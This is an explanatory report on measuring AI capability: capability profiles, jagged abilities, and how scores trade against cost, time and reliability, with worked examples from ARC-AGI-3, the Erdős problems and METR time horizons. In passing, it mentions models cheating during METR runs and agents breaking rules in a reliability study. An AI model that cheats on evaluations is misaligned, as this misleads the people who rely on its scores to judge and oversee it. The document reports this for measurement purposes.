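An ability of 4.25 in planning means little to most readers without a human reference point. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for providing one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of mental abilities. The plan divides this range into ten faculties:

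- Eight basic ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning).
- Two that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Testers would give AI systems secret tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools. A system's profile would show the percentage of these adults it outperforms on each faculty.

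Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not for all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated in people, a system exactly at the median on each would match or beat only one person in 1,024 on all ten. If people's scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be about 9%. Scoring above the median on every faculty is therefore much harder than "as good as a typical adult" suggests.

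So far this is a plan, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also expect that tools could make a test measure the wrong ability. For example, if a system looks up historical facts on the internet, a test meant to measure memory measures its ability to search instead.

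The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a simpler approach in June 2025. Its capability indicators describe five levels in each of several areas, and experts decide which level AI has reached. The ADeLe Team consider this less reliable than working from test results, but accept that it can be useful to policymakers. An expert panel can also consider abilities for which no good test exists, but outsiders can't easily check why the panel chose level 3 over level 2.

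*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) divides human intelligence into ten parts, based on a standard psychological classification of mental abilities, and adds up a system's scores on them to get a percentage. If each part is worth 10 points, a system with full marks on nine parts and zero on the tenth gets the same 90% as a system that scores 90% on every part. But if the first system can't remember anything from one day to the next, it would be much less useful for many jobs. The total is better for defining the goal than for comparing systems that fall short of it, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks on every part.

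A profile can also include minimum standards. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including capability, safety, fairness and human oversight. A system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets 0 for safety, whatever its other safety results are. This rule prevents a good average from hiding a serious safety problem, although it does not apply to a system at 19%. The framework has no default weights, and anyone who wants a total has to state and justify the weights before scoring. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in practice.

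### Jagged profiles

Researchers call an AI system's abilities *jagged* if they combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that are unusual in people. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved two open Erdős problems but failed most of the business processes in AutomationBench-AA under the strict rule. A manager would probably expect a person who could solve those problems to do better at office work. The comparison with people is only suggestive without human results on the same processes.

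Jaggedness is a practical problem because employers assign work based on which skills usually go together in people. Someone who writes a fluent legal summary can usually also keep track of which documents are in which folder, so few employers would test for that. They may need to test an AI system for it, because the system may have the first skill without the second.

The six systems in the workplace study all had similarly uneven profiles. Their average ability was 5.59 for *semantic memory* (knowledge of facts) and 0.29 for *object permanence* (roughly, keeping track of things that are out of sight). But Prunty and colleagues don't assume that the same level means the same difficulty on different scales. If the rubric for object permanence gives hard questions low ratings, every system will look weak at it. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that needed semantic memory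 and 46% of those that needed object permanence, a much smaller gap. Differences between systems on the same scale, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning, are safer to interpret.

It's consistent to believe that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged, though the ADeLe Team argue otherwise. Suppose three systems have levels of (5, 1), (6, 2) and (7, 3) on two abilities. Each is four levels better at the first ability than at the second, so all three are jagged. But their scores on the two abilities rise together perfectly, so a statistical analysis would find a single factor, which doesn't show how uneven each system's abilities are.

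If systems differ only in overall level, a single score is enough to rank them, but a profile is still necessary to decide whether even the best one can do a particular job.

### How far to trust the profiles

Researchers have to choose a profile's dimensions, and different teams might choose different ones. The ADeLe team could have used factor analysis to find the dimensions, but they point out that it would miss planning, for example, if all the tested models were equally good or equally bad at it. A list drawn up in advance can still include planning in that case.

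The ADeLe Team also say that the initial choice of dimensions matters less if researchers then check which ones help to predict results. This fits poorly with Zhou and colleagues' claim that none of the alternative lists they tried came close to theirs in predictive or explanatory power. Prediction is a good way to discover that a dimension is useless, but it is less helpful for finding a missing one because poor predictions don't show what to add. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that their list leaves out navigation and anything that involves images or robots.

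Another concern is that a language model rates the questions used to test language models. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and then agree on a common set of ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with this set averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly higher than the 0.83 among the people. Prunty and colleagues add that rating a question is a different task from answering it, and that people wrote the rubrics.

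GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models in the ADeLe study, and its results were the easiest to predict. Its results were also the easiest to predict with the LLaMA and GloVe predictors, which didn't use its ratings, so the reason is probably not that GPT-4o rates questions as hard when it would fail them itself.

Agreement between different language models is less reassuring. When Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate the same questions, the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 on the 16 abilities they kept. On the two they dropped, the correlations were 0.09 or lower. The raters were usually within one level of each other even where the correlation was low, but that is easy to achieve because most of the demands in that set are at levels 1 and 2.

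It can also be hard to tell abilities apart. If every question that demands a lot of logic also demands a lot of planning, a system that is weak at logic and one that is weak at planning will fail the same questions. In ADeLe, only two pairs of dimensions had correlations above 0.8, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the dimensions are distinct. Prunty and colleagues had to merge 16 abilities into eight. Both groups reasonably argue that such correlations depend on the available questions and don't prove that the abilities are the same. Better questions could separate them, but until those are written, a developer can't tell from a low score on a merged dimension which of the combined abilities to improve.

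The last difficulty is that rubrics and employees describe what a task demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised skill, but an AI system may succeed by recognising patterns from its training data. A system's profile could therefore make it look too weak at planning for work it does well. The opposite error could occur if a task that people find trivial requires something the system lacks. Researchers would have to compare the predictions with how systems perform once people use them at work to find out how often these errors happen.

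## Performance against cost, time and reliability

The score for each dimension in a capability profile depends on the resources the tester gave the system. Most systems score higher if they can work longer on a problem, try several times or use better tools. A benchmark score is therefore one point on a curve of the system's results against resources.

A second attempt is the simplest way to move along the curve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. Only four problems were the same both times, so the score rises from 13% to 17% if either run counts. (One run used OpenAI's web app and the other Epoch AI's harness, which may explain part of the difference.)

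Longer outputs improve a model's performance only if it can use them productively. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models do this. Training can therefore change how much a model gains from extra spending, as well as how well it does on a small budget.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations should report cost. Developers could raise an agent's accuracy simply by calling a model more often, so leaderboards that ignored cost favoured expensive agents. The same Princeton group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports cost next to accuracy. In 2025 the group tested nine models on nine benchmarks and found that more reasoning effort, which costs more, lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

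### Drawing a frontier from a table of runs

Suppose a tester runs two systems on the same tasks at three levels of effort.

| Run | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low effort | $1 | 40% | Yes |
| B, low effort | $2 | 35% | No |
| A, medium effort | $3 | 55% | Yes |
| B, medium effort | $5 | 62% | Yes |
| A, high effort | $10 | 60% | No |
| B, high effort | $12 | 75% | Yes |

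The frontier consists of every run that scores higher than all cheaper runs. The other runs are dominated. For example, B at medium effort is a better choice than A at high effort because it costs less and scores higher.

A buyer who needs a score of at least 60% would pay the least with B at medium effort, which costs $5 per task. A buyer who can spend only $4 per task would get the best score from A, at 55%. The two systems' curves cross between $3 and $5. A leaderboard that listed only each system's best score would rank B first, 75% to 60%, but that order is right only for buyers who can spend at least $5 per task.

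The best run also depends on what it costs to check the work. If a user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the expected cost is

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

If checking is free, A at low effort is cheapest, at $2.50 per success, and B at high effort costs $16. If a person has to spend $40 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to about $103 for A at low effort and about $69 for B at high effort. Cheap attempts therefore suit mathematics with automatic proof checking much better than legal work that a lawyer has to read. The formula also assumes that every task can be solved with enough tries, which is often false.

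### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a total cost for each of twelve runs. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

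| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Cost, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

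Only two of the twelve runs, max and high effort with the Provider Adapter, are on the frontier. The second costs about $1,500 more than the first and scores 1.3 points higher, a difference small enough that repeating the test might reverse it.

With the Standard harness, the frontier is a single run, because maximum effort gave the highest score at the lowest cost. More thinking probably reduced the total cost by getting Astra through the games in fewer turns. Astra scored half as much with low effort as with none, so more effort did not always raise the score.

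The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Every run with the Provider Adapter harness performed better and cost less than every run with the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster.

OpenAI announced that the 99.9% score had reached the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize reports both results but uses the Standard harness to compare companies, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how journalists, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The improvement is still very large, but the harness accounts for part of the gap between 99.9% and 7.8%.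 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retained reasoning and compression tripled its scores in tests with Sol.

A customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's service, with those features on, learns more from the Provider Adapter result than from the Standard figure. To compare Astra with a rival on that basis, the customer would need the rival's result with the features its own developer provides.

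ARC Prize also counts actions, because a system that learns a game by trying everything may be cheap to run but still need far more experience than a person. Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A chart of score against dollars doesn't show this kind of efficiency, which matters wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

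### What a bigger budget buys on the Erdős problems

In Epoch AI's test on 68 open Erdős problems, each attempt had a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

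Epoch AI lists the cost of every solution, which is enough to draw a rough curve of performance against cost. On problem 74, for example, Astra succeeded in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and four of the six cost less than $200. A single attempt with a $200 limit would therefore have had about a two-in-three chance of success. Adding up these chances across the problems gives the expected number of solutions at each limit.

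| Limit per attempt | Expected solutions out of 68 | Cost of trying all 68, at most | Cost per expected solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | $6,800 | $20,000 |
| $200 | 1.2 | $13,600 | $12,000 |
| $300 | 2.0 | $20,400 | $10,000 |
| $500 | 2.6 | $34,000 | $13,000 |
| $1,500 | 3.2 | $102,000 | $32,000 |

On these figures, $300 is close to the most economical spending limit. Higher limits yield more solutions, but at a rising cost per solution. The estimates are based on 14 successes, and the attempts differed in set-up. Estimates for limits above $300 may also be too low, because some failed attempts might have succeeded with more money.

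Time is a separate limit. The six solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, and the four to problem 126 took between 8 and 17. A mathematician who made one $300 attempt at each problem could expect two solutions with no deadline, but only one within ten hours. Running two attempts at each problem in parallel would raise the expected number within ten hours to 1.5, if the attempts are independent, and would cost up to twice as much.

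The score also depends on Astra's price. OpenAI hadn't published the price when Epoch AI ran the test, so the harness calculated Astra's costs at Sol's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, some attempts spent up to $572. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. If OpenAI had charged 26% less, that solution would have counted, bringing the total to three.

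### Two time horizons from one curve

A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a success rate the tester chooses. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

Both figures come from one fitted curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where σ is the logistic function, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. For an 80% chance, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings, so β is about 0.41.

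The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The 20%, 90% and 99% figures are derived from the two METR published and are less trustworthy. A few short tasks with faulty instructions or grading would flatten the curve and shrink the 99% horizon to almost nothing. Still, the table shows why "can do five-hour tasks" is a poor guide for someone who needs work done correctly nearly every time.

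The 50% and 80% horizons can also rank two systems differently. A hypothetical rival that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks would have a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a longer 80% horizon. Both systems would succeed 67% of the time on tasks of about 83 minutes. The rival would do better on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

Like pass@1, a horizon doesn't show whether a system that solves a task once would solve it again. (METR's treatment of runs in which a model cheats can also change a horizon a great deal.)

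### Whether reliability kept pace with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures aspects of reliability that an average success rate leaves out. It uses twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Still low for all models |
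| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence levels are more accurate, but often don't separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models, mostly minor or moderate |

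For each task, the consistency of outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The two hypothetical systems with 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 show what this adds. The one that always solves the same 39 tasks gets a consistency of 1. The one that solves each task in either one or two tries out of three gets 0.11.

Predictability has two parts, *calibration* and *discrimination*. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. An agent with good discrimination is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Recent models have become better calibrated on both of the study's benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on only one of them, and on the other some of the newest models do worse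 than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark, and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 simulated airline customer service tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. Each agent did every task five times and also received five rewordings of the instructions. In separate runs, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data.

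They conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The general comparison between accuracy and reliability is less secure than the individual results. Both are scored from 0 to 1, but a rise of 0.1 in one isn't equivalent to a rise of 0.1 in the other. The overall reliability score also includes robustness to faults and changed formats, where most models already scored near the maximum and had little room to improve. The low consistency of outcomes, the result that should worry a buyer, doesn't depend on this comparison.

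Consistency isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A sufficiently accurate agent must therefore be consistent, but at the success rates of most current agents on hard tasks, accuracy guarantees little consistency.

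The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. Some later evidence suggests that high scores still don't ensure dependable work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own staff's tasks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them were at the top of its capabilities index.

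Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that works unattended needs to be more reliable than one whose output a person reviews. They leave safety out of their overall score so that a good average doesn't obscure rare disasters. For example, an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks would score 0.99 for safety.

### Cheaper results and more expensive records

The cost frontier moves as developers release new models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast by combining benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted

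log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years

where the logit stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The last coefficient, β₂, is the change in cost at a fixed score. A value of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost, frontier models | 90% confidence interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
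| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a roughly five- to tenfold fall in cost each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1, so the software data are also compatible with rising costs. The frontier estimates are higher partly because the researchers removed any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, so new models that were no improvement don't slow the trend. That is appropriate for a buyer who always switches to the best offer, but the typical model on sale improved more slowly.

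Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but setting a new record takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. Some progress on benchmarks therefore reflects higher spending. When the researchers held cost constant, frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and software benchmarks.

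Price per token is a poor measure of what a task costs. Willison notes that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same list price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Yet Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so Fable 5.1 must have used more tokens or a more expensive mix of them.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that, at constant capability, the list price per token across the whole market fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

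The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's November revision no longer makes this claim. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and every interval for the change in price per task includes both rises and falls.

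A 40% fall is far slower than the falls Gundlach and colleagues found, and slower still than the 13-fold annual fall Epoch AI reported in September 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, while Zhu's main index tracks list prices across all models. Zhu's data on cost per task include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test its figure. It's fairly safe to say that the lowest price of a given result has fallen a lot, but nobody has shown how fast the price of a typical completed task is changing.

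Zhu also tested how much the trend depends on the capability scale. Six benchmarks showed signs that newer models might have trained on them. Removing these six barely changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, removing them cut the estimated annual fall in price by more than half. A price at constant capability depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so a scale can rank models well and still give the wrong rate of progress.

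AI can remain affordable even as costs at the frontier rise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs are rising because models are completing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks at their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, and that this share hasn't grown.

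The estimate leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and half the attempts at such tasks fail. If checking is free and a user can keep trying, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human cost. If checking each attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task, the cost per success rises to 46%. The AI would still be cheaper, but most of the cost would be human time spent checking.

### Objections to measuring cost

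Prices are partly business decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch. This moves the model to a fifth of its old cost on any cost chart, without any technical change. The chart is still valid for buyers, who pay the new price, but the shift is a serious problem for anyone using it to study technical progress.

Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models because any company can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of a given score on these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Without the effect of cheaper hardware, it fell by a factor of roughly three a year, which they attribute to better methods. A simpler precaution is to publish the number of tokens as well as the price, as Epoch AI did for Astra, so that others can recalculate the cost.

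OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. The seller would then bear the cost of failed attempts, and buyers could compare prices per completed task. Buyers and sellers would still have to agree on what counts as completed.

Developers often don't disclose their budgets. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's list gives no costs for outside solutions, so those solutions can't be plotted on the same curve as Epoch AI's own runs. A proof published without a budget still shows that a system can solve the problem, but not whether anyone else could afford to do the same.

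Curves are also expensive to measure. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $359,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best Standard run alone. Gundlach and colleagues worry that such costs shut out academic researchers and leave testing to private companies that may not publish their cost data. Measuring reliability adds to the cost because it requires repeated runs.

Testers can save money by recording how much the system has spent when it solves each problem. A single run with a $300 limit then also shows which problems it had solved after $100 or $200. This works less well if the system knows its budget and paces itself. In Epoch AI's test, Astra could see how much money it had left, but because of the pricing error, the display still showed about $140 remaining when it had spent $300. Astra might have worked differently with a correct display.
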